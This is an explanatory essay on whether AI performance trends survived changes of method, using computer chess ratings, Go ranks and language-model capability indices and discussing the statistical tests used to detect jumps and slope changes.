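# Whether AI performance trends survived past changes of method

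## What it means for a performance trend to survive a change of method

A performance trend is a series of scores on one fixed measure over time, such as the yearly rating of the best chess program or the error rate of the best image classifier at each annual contest. In artificial intelligence (AI), a number of these series have moved fairly steadily for years, and forecasters often extend them to estimate what later systems will be able to do, and when. But the techniques behind the scores change. Chess programmers replaced hand-written rules for judging positions with neural networks that learn to judge them, and builders of image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models (programs that learn to predict and produce text) have also replaced their techniques. Past results mostly show whether a line drawn through the old systems also fits the new ones, and the answer differs from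 field to field. However, people who argue about this often mean different things by "fits".

The Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even if language models cannot reach human-level general intelligence and the field needs a new "paradigm", the best forecast is still to extend the present trend. Its reasoning is that laboratories will switch when adding scale to the old approach stops producing results, and that the new approach will most likely begin where the old one stopped, "going at the same rate". This forecast combines two claims, that performance will not jump or drop at the switch and that it will keep improving at the same speed, and either could be false while the other is true.

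Some people reject extrapolating from performance trends altogether. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that anyone can find a measure that follows a straight line, such as perplexity, which scores how badly a model predicts the next word. Nobody knows in advance what level of perplexity corresponds to what level of chess skill, so the objection would apply even if the line stayed straight.

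### Records, aggregates and methods

Most of the trends in dispute are frontier records, which give the best score any system had achieved by each date. A frontier record can rise or stay flat but never fall, so it doesn't show when a team tries a new technique and gets worse results. The way advances are dated also affects the record. Under *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group AI Impacts wrote for a study of sudden technological advances, researchers enter the best figure they are confident of at each date. If they know only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they enter it in 2015, which can make five years of gradual improvement look like one step.

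An aggregate trend pools many systems, methods or tests, so that no single method produces all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an example. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach behind it at the research institute Epoch AI, with co-authors from Google DeepMind. They took 1,324 scores that 179 language models had obtained on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and assumed that each score follows

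score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, even models that never sat the same test. The price is that a smooth aggregate says little about its parts. A change of method could upend results on two of the 38 benchmarks and barely move the index.

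A change of method is the replacement of the main technique behind the best systems. The method has changed if the new record-holders discard the part that contributed most to the old ones' performance and put something else in its place. Making that part bigger, faster or better tuned is ordinary improvement, however large the gain. For example, a chess program changes method when a learned network replaces its hand-written evaluation rules, but not when it moves to a faster processor. The same test can separate the two kinds of change in lists of "paradigms", which tend to mix them. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks includes both modern deep learning (2010) and the training of chatbots on human feedback (2022), though the human feedback left the underlying language model intact.

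Reasoning models are hard to classify as a change of method. They are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outputs) to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers added this training stage to the older kind of language model, so on a strict reading they replaced nothing. Yet the added stage seems to account for much of the progress that followed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves for reasoning and non-reasoning models, but it also notes that the two groups are not cleanly separated, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at answering time and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. It seems fairest to call this a partial change of method, which makes it weaker evidence about what would happen if developers dropped language models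 for something else.

### The Elo scale

Ratings of game-playing programs use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. If one player is rated d points above another, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a 100-point lead expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64% of the available points. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 91%. The formula depends only on the gap, so a 100-point lead means 64% whether the players are beginners or the two best programs in the world. This is why it makes sense to measure progress in points per year. The absolute number has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it, so a rating from one list does not carry over to another.

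### Four senses of survival

In an invented rating list, the best program starts at 2000 and gains exactly 50 points a year for ten years, reaching 2500. Programmers then change method, and a forecaster who has not noticed extends the old line. In the jump version, the new method adds 200 points at once, and then the old rate of 50 points a year resumes. In the doubling version, the best program gains 100 points a year from then on, with no initial jump.

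| Years after the change | Forecast | Jump version | Error | Doubling version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2550 | 2750 | 200 | 2600 | 50 |
| 4 | 2700 | 2900 | 200 | 2900 | 200 |
| 5 | 2750 | 2950 | 200 | 3000 | 250 |
| 10 | 3000 | 3200 | 200 | 3500 | 500 |

In one sense, a trend survives if there is no jump, meaning a one-off rise above the earlier trend line. By this definition, the trend does not survive in the jump version, where the 200 extra points are a four-year discontinuity at the earlier rate of 50 points a year. It does survive in the doubling version, where the first new rating is only one year ahead of the earlier trend.

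Survival can also mean the absence of a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress, and by this definition the verdicts are reversed. The two senses give different results for real records too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* presents the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of technology, propellers and turbojets among them, each improved until it neared its limits and then replaced. Over a long enough period, the record looks like one rising curve. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists only one jump of more than ten years in that record, a 19-year jump in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set a new mark. But at the same point the record's average growth rose eightfold, from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. The slope later fell to zero when the record stopped at around 3,500 km/h, once nobody had sufficient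 reason to build anything faster.

A forecaster needs to know whether the old line predicted the later scores. After five years, the line is 200 points too low in the jump version and 250 too low in the doubling version. By the Elo formula, the real best program would score about 76% against the program the forecaster expected in the first case and 81% in the second. In the jump version, the forecaster can restart the old line from the latest rating and be right from then on, with every level arriving four years earlier than first forecast. In the doubling version, the forecaster also needs a new estimate of the rate, because a forecast at the old rate falls another year behind every year. Someone who checked after only one year would have found the forecast nearly right in the doubling version, although its error eventually grows much larger than in the jump version.

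In the last sense, a trend survives if a given gain in the measure still means what it used to. A trend can fail this test even when its numbers hold up. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon for each major language model. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for the AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but the fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the plotted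 horizons, but their result implies that a series crossing the flat stretch can climb quickly because of how the time scale relates to difficulty, even if the models are not improving any faster.

Test tasks and training tasks can also grow more alike. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker suspects that the tasks that give the most information about time horizons have become more like the tasks developers train their models on, partly because both need answers that a computer can check easily. The measured gains would then be real but would describe a shrinking part of what people want from the systems. Becker also offers other explanations, and he still defends the habit of drawing straight lines.

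### Measuring a jump in years

To find jumps in a trend, AI Impacts divides the progress at each new data point by the trend's earlier average yearly rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged 2 units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group reports jumps of at least ten years as "substantial" and those of at least a hundred as "large".

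The invented example with a jump gains 250 points in its first year, which is five years' worth of progress and so a discontinuity of four years. That is below the ten-year threshold. *Historic trends in chess AI* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports a real four-year discontinuity in 2008, which is also below it. Ten years is a sensible threshold for picking out the great surprises in the history of technology, but a poor one for deciding whether a five-year forecast was accurate.

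The calculation also mostly misses changes of slope. Growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more when it fitted one straight line to all the records. It found four jumps, of 12 to 25 years, only after dividing the history into several lines. The choice of curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which steepens faster. AI Impacts leaves such choices to the judgement of its researchers, who treat a faster rate as a new trend only from the third point onwards.

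Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress also works poorly when that progress was slow or irregular. The jump is divided by the old rate, so if a record had hardly moved, even a modest gain can count as centuries of progress. AI Impacts therefore checks separately whether each jump clearly departs from a well-established trend, and calls those that do "robust". Of the 88 substantial discontinuities it found in 38 trends, 20 were robust. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so even that figure overstates how common they are elsewhere.

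### Fitting a breakpoint

To look for a change of slope, an analyst can fit one straight line to the whole series, then a line that bends at some date, and compare. The date of the bend is the breakpoint. A bent line has two extra parameters (the date and the second slope) and can always fit at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For n data points and k parameters it is

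BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the fitted line; the lower value wins. With 20 data points the two extra parameters cost 2 ln 20, about 6, and the bent line has to cut the squared error by roughly 26% to pay for them.

A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, applies this to METR's record-setting models, and the bent line did better. Its author then deleted a random fifth of the points, thousands of times, and concluded that the bend was not due to chance. When a commenter asked how much the date of the bend varied across these trials, the author was surprised to find that the median estimate was April 2024 but the 5th to 95th percentile range ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure that a series bent without being able to say which change of method coincided with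 the bend.

A line that can bend but not break also gives the wrong slopes when there is a jump. Suppose an analyst fits such a line to the sixteen yearly ratings of the jump version, eleven from before the change and five from after, with the bend at the change. The best fit shows progress speeding up from 56 points a year to 92, although the true rate was 50 throughout. The line cannot step upwards, so it becomes steeper instead. Two separate lines, free to differ in height as well as slope, would avoid this error but need one more parameter.

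False alarms are common. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which progress was steady apart from noise, let a program choose the best breakpoint, and counted an acceleration whenever the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio (a cruder rule than BIC). On average, the program reported a nonexistent acceleration 38% of the time, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the window. The same procedure caught a real doubling of the rate within two or three months under moderate noise, but that speed comes with the false alarms. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag periods that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI's summary of the paper adds that real accelerations may build up gradually, whereas the method assumes a single sharp bend.

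### The forecast test

A forecast test fits a trend using only the data available at some date, extends it, and measures its error against later data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies whose costs tend to fall exponentially. They modeled each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock whose effect persists. From this model they derived how large forecast errors should be for each number of years ahead, and the errors in their historical tests agreed well with these predictions.

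The use of such a yardstick is that it says when a miss is big enough to count. In the simplest case, with independent shocks of typical size s each year, m years of past data and a forecast T years ahead, the typical error is

s × √(T + T²/m).

The T under the root comes from future shocks. The T²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, and it shrinks as the history lengthens. If the invented rating list has shocks of 50 points a year and ten years of history, the typical five-year error is about 137 points, so misses of 200 and 250 are less than two typical errors and could be bad luck. With shocks of 20 points, the typical error is 55, and both misses are clear failures. With the larger shocks and only three years of history, the typical error is 183, and the test could hardly detect a change of method that brought four years of progress at once.

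Whether a trend survives depends largely on the cutoff and on how far ahead the analyst looks. The doubling version appears to hold after one year and to fail after ten. A cutoff just before the change of method makes the test hard, and Ho and colleagues deliberately placed one there, in September 2024, when the first reasoning models were appearing. A cutoff a year or two later would include the new method in the fitted data and make the test easy to pass. A trend may also pass once by luck, so Epoch AI's comparison of curves repeats the test with one more observation each time.

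A good fit to existing data is no substitute for a forecast test. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, and it implied that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. The comparison favoured the sigmoid because it was fitted to minimise error in the horizons themselves, which lets the few longest ones dominate, while METR had fitted the logarithms. Ge and colleagues say that the two fits are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. According to Astral Codex Ten's essay on sigmoids, the next model released after their analysis landed well off the sigmoid's predicted curve. One release cannot establish that growth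 is exponential, but the sigmoid's closer fit to past data did not help to predict that release.

Fifteen data points is not unusual for this subject. Becker estimates that METR's trend has an effective number of about 20. He thinks that is too few to tell a break from noise reliably, though this gets easier with every release. Having so few points can hide a real break as easily as it can make a false one appear. On WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, Epoch AI found that a single straight line fitted best and that progress had not sped up with reasoning models. But it had only about a year of scores from before those models, and it says that such a short baseline leaves little power to detect a change.

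## Computer chess from search engines to neural evaluation

Computer chess has an unusually long performance trend, and programmers changed method near the end of it. From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another on standard machines and published their ratings. The top rating on its list rose by about 50 Elo points a year for decades. Between 2017 and 2020 the strongest programs replaced hand-written rules for judging positions with neural networks, and the switch is barely visible in the ratings. The one striking jump, in 2008, had other causes.

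### How a classical engine chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, has two main parts: a search that looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation that assigns a number to each position where the search stops. In a classical engine, programmers write the evaluation by hand, giving points for each piece, adding a little for a safe king and subtracting a little for weak pawns. The engine then works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side picks its own best move, to get a value for every move it could play now.

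A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching six moves deep (three by each side) means examining nearly two billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this number without changing the answer. Suppose the engine finds that move A leaves it at least slightly ahead, then finds a reply to move B that leaves it a pawn behind. The opponent can always choose that reply, so B is worse than A and the engine can skip the other replies to B. If the engine tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions. Each extra level then multiplies the work by about six instead of 35. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) cites a matching estimate by Levy and Newborn that an engine needs six times the speed to search one level deeper.

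Later engines also searched unpromising moves to a shallower depth and followed forcing lines further. This sometimes made them miss a good move, a risk that alpha-beta pruning doesn't carry. Through the 1990s and 2000s, programmers got better at deciding what to skip, and they tuned their evaluation rules over large numbers of test games. These were all improvements within one method, which was enough for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the SSDF's leader passed the highest human rating in 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902.

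### AlphaZero, Leela and NNUE

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had no hand-written evaluation. It used a large neural network, trained on games the program played against itself, to estimate who was winning and which moves were worth examining. Its search followed those estimates and looked at far fewer positions than a classical engine. In 2018 volunteers began training Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same principles.

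AlphaZero's strength is hard to place on the Swedish SSDF rating scale. AI Impacts estimated its rating at just below 3500 from a small, unclearly labelled figure in DeepMind's paper. The best program on the SSDF list at the end of 2017 was rated 3406. If the two scales matched, the gap would equal about two years of ordinary progress, but the ratings come from different pools of players.

Shogi programmers had meanwhile found a way to put a neural network inside a classical engine for their game, a Japanese relative of chess. An efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) is small and takes simple inputs, such as which piece stands where. Each move changes only a few of those inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, adopted the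 technique on 6 August 2020. As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, the developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions and kept the alpha-beta search.

The neural network halved Stockfish's speed to more than 50 million positions a second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, but its more accurate evaluation more than made up for this. The Chess Programming Wiki reports that the neural version was at least 80 Elo points ahead in the project's own tests in August 2020. Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation three years later, when it was about 250 points weaker, according to project documentation on the chess server Lichess (2024).

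### Taking the 2008 jump apart

AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the SSDF chess engine ratings between 1984 and 2018. The only one it found was in 2008, when the best rating rose from 2935 to 3238 in one year. At the earlier average of about 57 points a year, that 303-point gain would have taken just over five years, so it put the ratings four years ahead of the trend.

The SSDF had moved its leading programs to a new test machine at the same time as Deep Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top. The new machine had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, which is a reasonable estimate of what the machine contributed. That leaves about 180 points for the engine, or a discontinuity of roughly two years instead of four.

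Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, support this reading. Neither changed hardware in 2008, and both show a large jump when the new Rybka appeared. These lists also have flaws. All the top engines on the CEGT list lost about 200 points together in 2012, presumably because the testers changed their method, and a CCRL tester told Grace that the late jumps in its series probably had a similar cause. But the same error is unlikely to have affected all three lists in the same month.

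The largest jump in the record came from Rybka, a classical engine, so it happened without a change of method. The rapid gains did not continue, and the SSDF's best rating was 17 points lower in 2012 than in 2008. Writing in 2013, Grace saw decades of steady progress, then one leap and no further gains. Progress resumed soon afterwards, by which time the old trend line had almost caught up with actual ratings.

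### What neural evaluation did to the ratings

Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) extends the series to 2023. Its compilers read the ratings up to 2019 off a Chess.com video based on SSDF data and took later ones from the SSDF's lists, so it is not an independent check. The table compares some of the SSDF's year-end ratings with a line that starts at the 2007 rating and rises by 50 points a year, the average rate since 1985.

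| Year | Best program | Rating | Line from 2007 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 2985 | +253 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3221 | 3185 | +36 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | 3366 | 3385 | −19 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | 3485 | +17 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 (NNUE) | 3573 | 3585 | −12 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.29.0 | 3586 | 3735 | −149 |

NNUE produced no visible step in the ratings. The best rating rose by 44 points in 2020, an ordinary gain for one year. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) rates Stockfish 12, the first release with a neural network, 18 points above Stockfish 11, which is 23 points above Stockfish 10. Each of these ratings has a margin of error of roughly 25 to 35 points.

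Stockfish's developers measured a much bigger gain. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, says that the figure in the title came from internal tests and that matches on Chess.com's system confirmed it. Part of the difference comes from the choice of opponent, because the rating gap tends to be larger when a new version plays mainly against its predecessor than when it plays a mixed field. Between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, for example, the project's own tests showed a gain of 631 points, while the CCRL list showed 379.

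After 2020 the SSDF record rose only 13 points in three years, but engines kept improving. Pohl (2026), who tests Stockfish versions under constant conditions, rates Stockfish 16 (June 2023) at 3811 points and Stockfish 19 (September 2026) at 3905. That is a gain of about 29 points a year among engines that all use NNUE. This is slower than the historical rate, but Pohl's scale and opponents differ from the SSDF's, so comparing the two rates cannot show how much progress slowed.

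### Draws and test machines

Very strong engines mostly draw, and draws limit how far apart two ratings can be. Schröder (2025), in *AI Rating List*, reports a 3,000-game match between Leela and Stockfish 17.1 in which 2,126 games were drawn. Even if one engine had won all the remaining games, it would have scored only 65%, a gap of about 104 points. At a draw rate of 90%, the largest possible gap is 35 points, less than one year's progress at the old rate. The better engine may therefore have improved a great deal and still be unable to win more games against an opponent that seldom loses.

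Pohl tries to reduce draws by starting games from lopsided openings. These openings favour White so heavily that Black won only 41 of 39,000 games, yet 63% were still drawn. His ratings therefore measure how well engines convert an advantage or defend a difficult position, while a list that uses normal openings measures how often they win ordinary games.

Small samples also make SSDF ratings less reliable. The SSDF's final list (Sandin, 2023, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*) puts Stockfish 16 9 points above Stockfish 15, with a margin of about 50 either way after 200 games. The Stockfish project claims that version 16 gained up to 50 points in self-play. The SSDF's May 2022 list puts Stockfish 14 below Stockfish 13, although the project reports that the newer version won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports that Leela's leading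 version entered the list at 3610, the first rating above 3600. By December, with twice as many games, its rating had dropped to 3586.

The test machines changed too. The association's leading engines ran on an eight-core processor from 2017, and Leela, which led at the end of 2022 and 2023, ran on a graphics card. In the May 2022 list, five engines have ratings on both the eight-core machine and its four-core predecessor, and the newer machine raised their ratings by between 26 points (Chiron) and 103 (Marvin). Absolute ratings are even less comparable across lists. Stockfish 18 is rated 3875 on Pohl's list. On the variant lists in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), it is rated 3829 in one form of chess with shuffled starting positions and 4093 in another.

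### Separating the engine from the machine

If most of the 50 points a year came from faster computers, a smooth trend would be little evidence of whether changes of software method disturb progress. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the gain but called the estimates very noisy. In one experiment Grace describes, the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other in the 1970s and found that each extra level of search was worth about 200 points up to a rating of 2000, and less above that. Levy and Newborn applied the 200-point figure to the 1980s and found that hardware explained all the progress, which Grace considered implausible.

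The SSDF record allows a rough check of software's share of the gains, because the association kept the same machine for years at a time. The best rating rose by 226 points on one machine between 2001 and 2007, by 128 on the next between 2008 and 2016, and by 172 on the one after between 2017 and 2021. Better engines must have produced these gains, which make up 526 of the 869 points added over the whole period. The rest came in the two years when the machine changed. If Rybka's 180 points in 2008 are also counted as software gains, software's share rises to about 80%. The record covers only two decades, in which the SSDF rarely upgraded its computers, so it does not contradict Grace's estimate for a much longer period.

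A more direct approach is to run engines on machines from another era. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for such experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted one experiment to run a new engine on an old machine and find how little computing it needs to beat the old engine. This measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for. The other would give an old engine more computing until it played as well as the new one. That result also reflects the new engine's better fit to large computers, so the two answers can differ widely.

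After running new engines on old hardware, the LessWrong user hippke tested old engines on new hardware in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. In the first attempt, Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, which shows that the gap is huge but does not measure it. In the second, Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed about 32 times the computing to match Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same years, and eight times the computing gained Stockfish 3 only 189 points.

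The post divides those 189 points by the gap between the two versions, 379 points on CCRL or 631 in self-play, and concludes that computing explains 30–50% of progress. This seems too high because CCRL adjusts its tests to one reference machine, so its 379 points already measure software alone, and the hardware gain should be added to them. Hardware then supplied 189 of 568 points, or a third. Counting doublings of speed gives a similar share, since the software gain was worth five and the hardware gain three. All the test games were very short, and hippke only assumed that longer ones would give the same result.

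Neural networks make it harder to separate hardware progress from software progress. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that they win mainly because new hardware made them practical, while the algorithms are old. In hippke's earlier tests, Leela gained strength from extra computing about as steadily as classical engines did, but it did relatively worse on small computing budgets. A match between two finished engines also leaves out the computing used for training. The Stockfish project calls the open data from Leela's developers essential for training its networks, and producing that data took large amounts of computing. An engine that looks like pure software progress on the test machine may therefore owe much of its strength to hardware used elsewhere.

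### Felten's straight line

In 2018 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), used the chess record to argue against expecting an explosion in machine intelligence. Computer speed and algorithms had improved exponentially, but the best Elo rating had risen linearly, so exponential growth in AI inputs sometimes yields much slower growth in performance. Felten answered two objections in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*.

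Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is really exponential improvement. Felten agreed that exponentiating Elo ratings gives a scale that makes identical predictions, using ratios instead of differences. On that scale, 50 points a year becomes growth of about 33% a year. He defended the ordinary scale as more natural because chess officials chose it long before this debate, and the United States federation spaces its skill classes evenly on it, 200 points apart. This defence is weak because it shows that the scale suits human players, but not that equal steps on it are equal steps in intelligence. One commenter also pointed out that game results only rank players.

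Other readers said that AlphaZero, which was missing from Felten's graph, invalidated his argument. Felten replied that AlphaZero was already close to the highest possible rating. He considered a player who errs in 1% of positions, in games of 50 moves. He estimated that she would play half her games without error, and a perfect opponent could do no better than draw those. Even if she lost all the others, she would score at least 25%, so perfect play could be rated at most about 200 points above her. He cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3600, with Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero perhaps at 3500. At 50 points a year, growth could continue for only a couple of years.

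This forecast held up very well on the SSDF list, where the best rating was 3573 in 2020 and 3586 three years later. Its success does not prove that engines now play almost perfectly, since the new versions Pohl tests keep beating their predecessors from difficult openings. One of Felten's readers, a correspondence chess master, proposed a better test, which would count the mistakes engines make in positions with at most seven pieces. Computers have already worked out the result of every such position. Felten's reply also answered only part of the objection. He showed that a new method could not raise chess ratings much further, but a new method could still bring a jump or faster progress in a field where the best systems have more room to improve.

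### Four verdicts

The chess trend survived the change of method in the sense that it did not jump. AlphaZero may have been about two years ahead of the trend, on a loosely comparable scale, and the best SSDF rating did not rise unusually when NNUE arrived. Stockfish's internal tests show a larger gain of 130 points, but self-play inflates that figure, and even 130 points would be less than three years of progress at the old rate.

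The rate of improvement is harder to judge. The SSDF's best rating rose by 56 points a year from 2017 to 2020, compared with 41 a year over the previous four years, a difference well within the usual variation. After 2020 the rating levelled off. Neural evaluation clearly did not speed up the rise in ratings, and the later slowdown was probably due more to draws than to the new method, since a classical engine would also have drawn more games as it got stronger.

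The line forecast ratings well at most horizons. Yearly gains from 1985 to 2007 varied by about 40 points around their average, so by the random-walk formula of Farmer and Lafond, a forecast made in 2007 for 2020 should typically miss by about 180 points, but it missed by only 12. Yet the same forecast was 253 points too low after one year, about six times the typical one-year error. A forecast starting from the 2017 rating, just before the change of method, would have been 17 points too low for 2020 and 120 too high for 2023. A miss of 120 over six years is close to the typical error, so judged on the ratings alone, even the recent flattening is weak evidence against the line.

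Elo points did not keep the same meaning through the change of method. The Elo formula still predicts scores within each pool of engines, but an improvement that gained 130 points in Stockfish's own matches gained 18 on the Swedish SSDF list. Ratings are also no longer tied to human play. The SSDF last calibrated its scale against people in 2000, and Pohl calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines this strong cannot be given a realistic human rating. The SSDF discontinued its list at the end of 2023, leaving the longest rating series in computer chess without a successor on the same scale.

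## Computer Go before and after AlphaGo

Go programmers changed their main technique twice in about ten years. In 2006 they began to replace hand-written knowledge of the game with large numbers of random simulated games, and in late 2014 they began adding deep neural networks. Over three decades the best programs improved by an average of about one handicap stone a year, but progress was slow before 2006, fast until 2012 and then stalled. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, ended the standstill by beating a professional in October 2015. Whether it broke the trend or returned to it depends partly on how one converts ratings into stones.

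### From expert knowledge to random playouts

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Judging who is ahead was an even bigger obstacle for Go programs than the number of moves. A chess program can get a rough idea by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's worth depends on what happens around it many moves later.

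Programmers at first tried to write expert knowledge into their Go programs. These programs recognised patterns of stones, ran small local searches on questions such as whether a group could escape capture, and combined the results. According to *Computer Go*, a description from October 2007, they handled many situations well but had glaring weaknesses. They also gained almost nothing from faster computers.

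Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, judges positions without expert evaluation. The program plays a position out to the end thousands of times, using random or nearly random moves, and records who wins. A move that wins 60% of these playouts is probably better than one that wins 45%. For each playout, the program starts from the current position and follows moves it has already examined, preferring those that have done well or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to its tree, plays one random game from there, and records the result for every move along the path. The program therefore spends more playouts on good moves, and the tree grows deepest where the choice matters.

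More computing power means more playouts, and many processors can run them at once. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, reports that faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006 but began to help again after the 2006 change. The new method replaced the old evaluation and also made better use of existing hardware.

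### AlphaGo's two networks

Random playouts misjudge many positions and waste computation on pointless moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce both problems. The policy network suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, and it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, up from a previous best of 44%. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, DeepMind improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against its own earlier versions, then used that copy to generate 30 million games and trained the value network on one position from each.

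At each point in the tree, AlphaGo tries the move with the highest value of

average result + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the probability the policy network gives the move, n is how often the search has already tried it, N is the number of trials of all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 trials. Move A has P = 0.4, 60 trials and an average result of 0.50, so its total is about 0.57. Move B has P = 0.1, only 4 trials and an average of 0.40, but its bonus is 0.20, which brings it to 0.60. The search tries B next, and B's bonus shrinks each time it does so. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

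AlphaGo kept the tree search and playouts of older programs, but most of its strength came from its policy and value networks, which makes it a change of method by the definition used for chess. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of switching off parts of the program on the same machine. The full version had an Elo rating of 2890. The rating fell to 2177 without playouts, 2416 without the value network, and 2077 without the policy network. With neither network it fell to 1457, well below the best older programs. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, dropped playouts altogether.

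### The record before AlphaGo

Go players measure strength in ranks. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game begins. Professionals have a separate dan scale. The best continuous record of programs' strength is the ranks they have earned by playing people online on the KGS Go server.

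Ratings data from before KGS is poor. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the leading program The Many Faces of Go, that early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace uses informed guesses to estimate that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The other early evidence comes from exhibition games. In the Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000, the best program played strong teenagers for prizes, taking fewer handicap stones as programs improved. Progress averaged a little under one stone a year but was uneven, with a four-stone gain in one year and none over another three.

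Other matches suggest an even slower rate. At the end of 1997, Handtalk, then the leading program, was given 11 handicap stones and won two of three games against Taiwanese trainee professionals, which is about 6 kyu by computer-go.info's conversion. Zen reached 1 dan on KGS in 2009, so the best programs had gained roughly six ranks in eleven or twelve years, or about half a rank a year. The two rating systems differ, so this rate is approximate.

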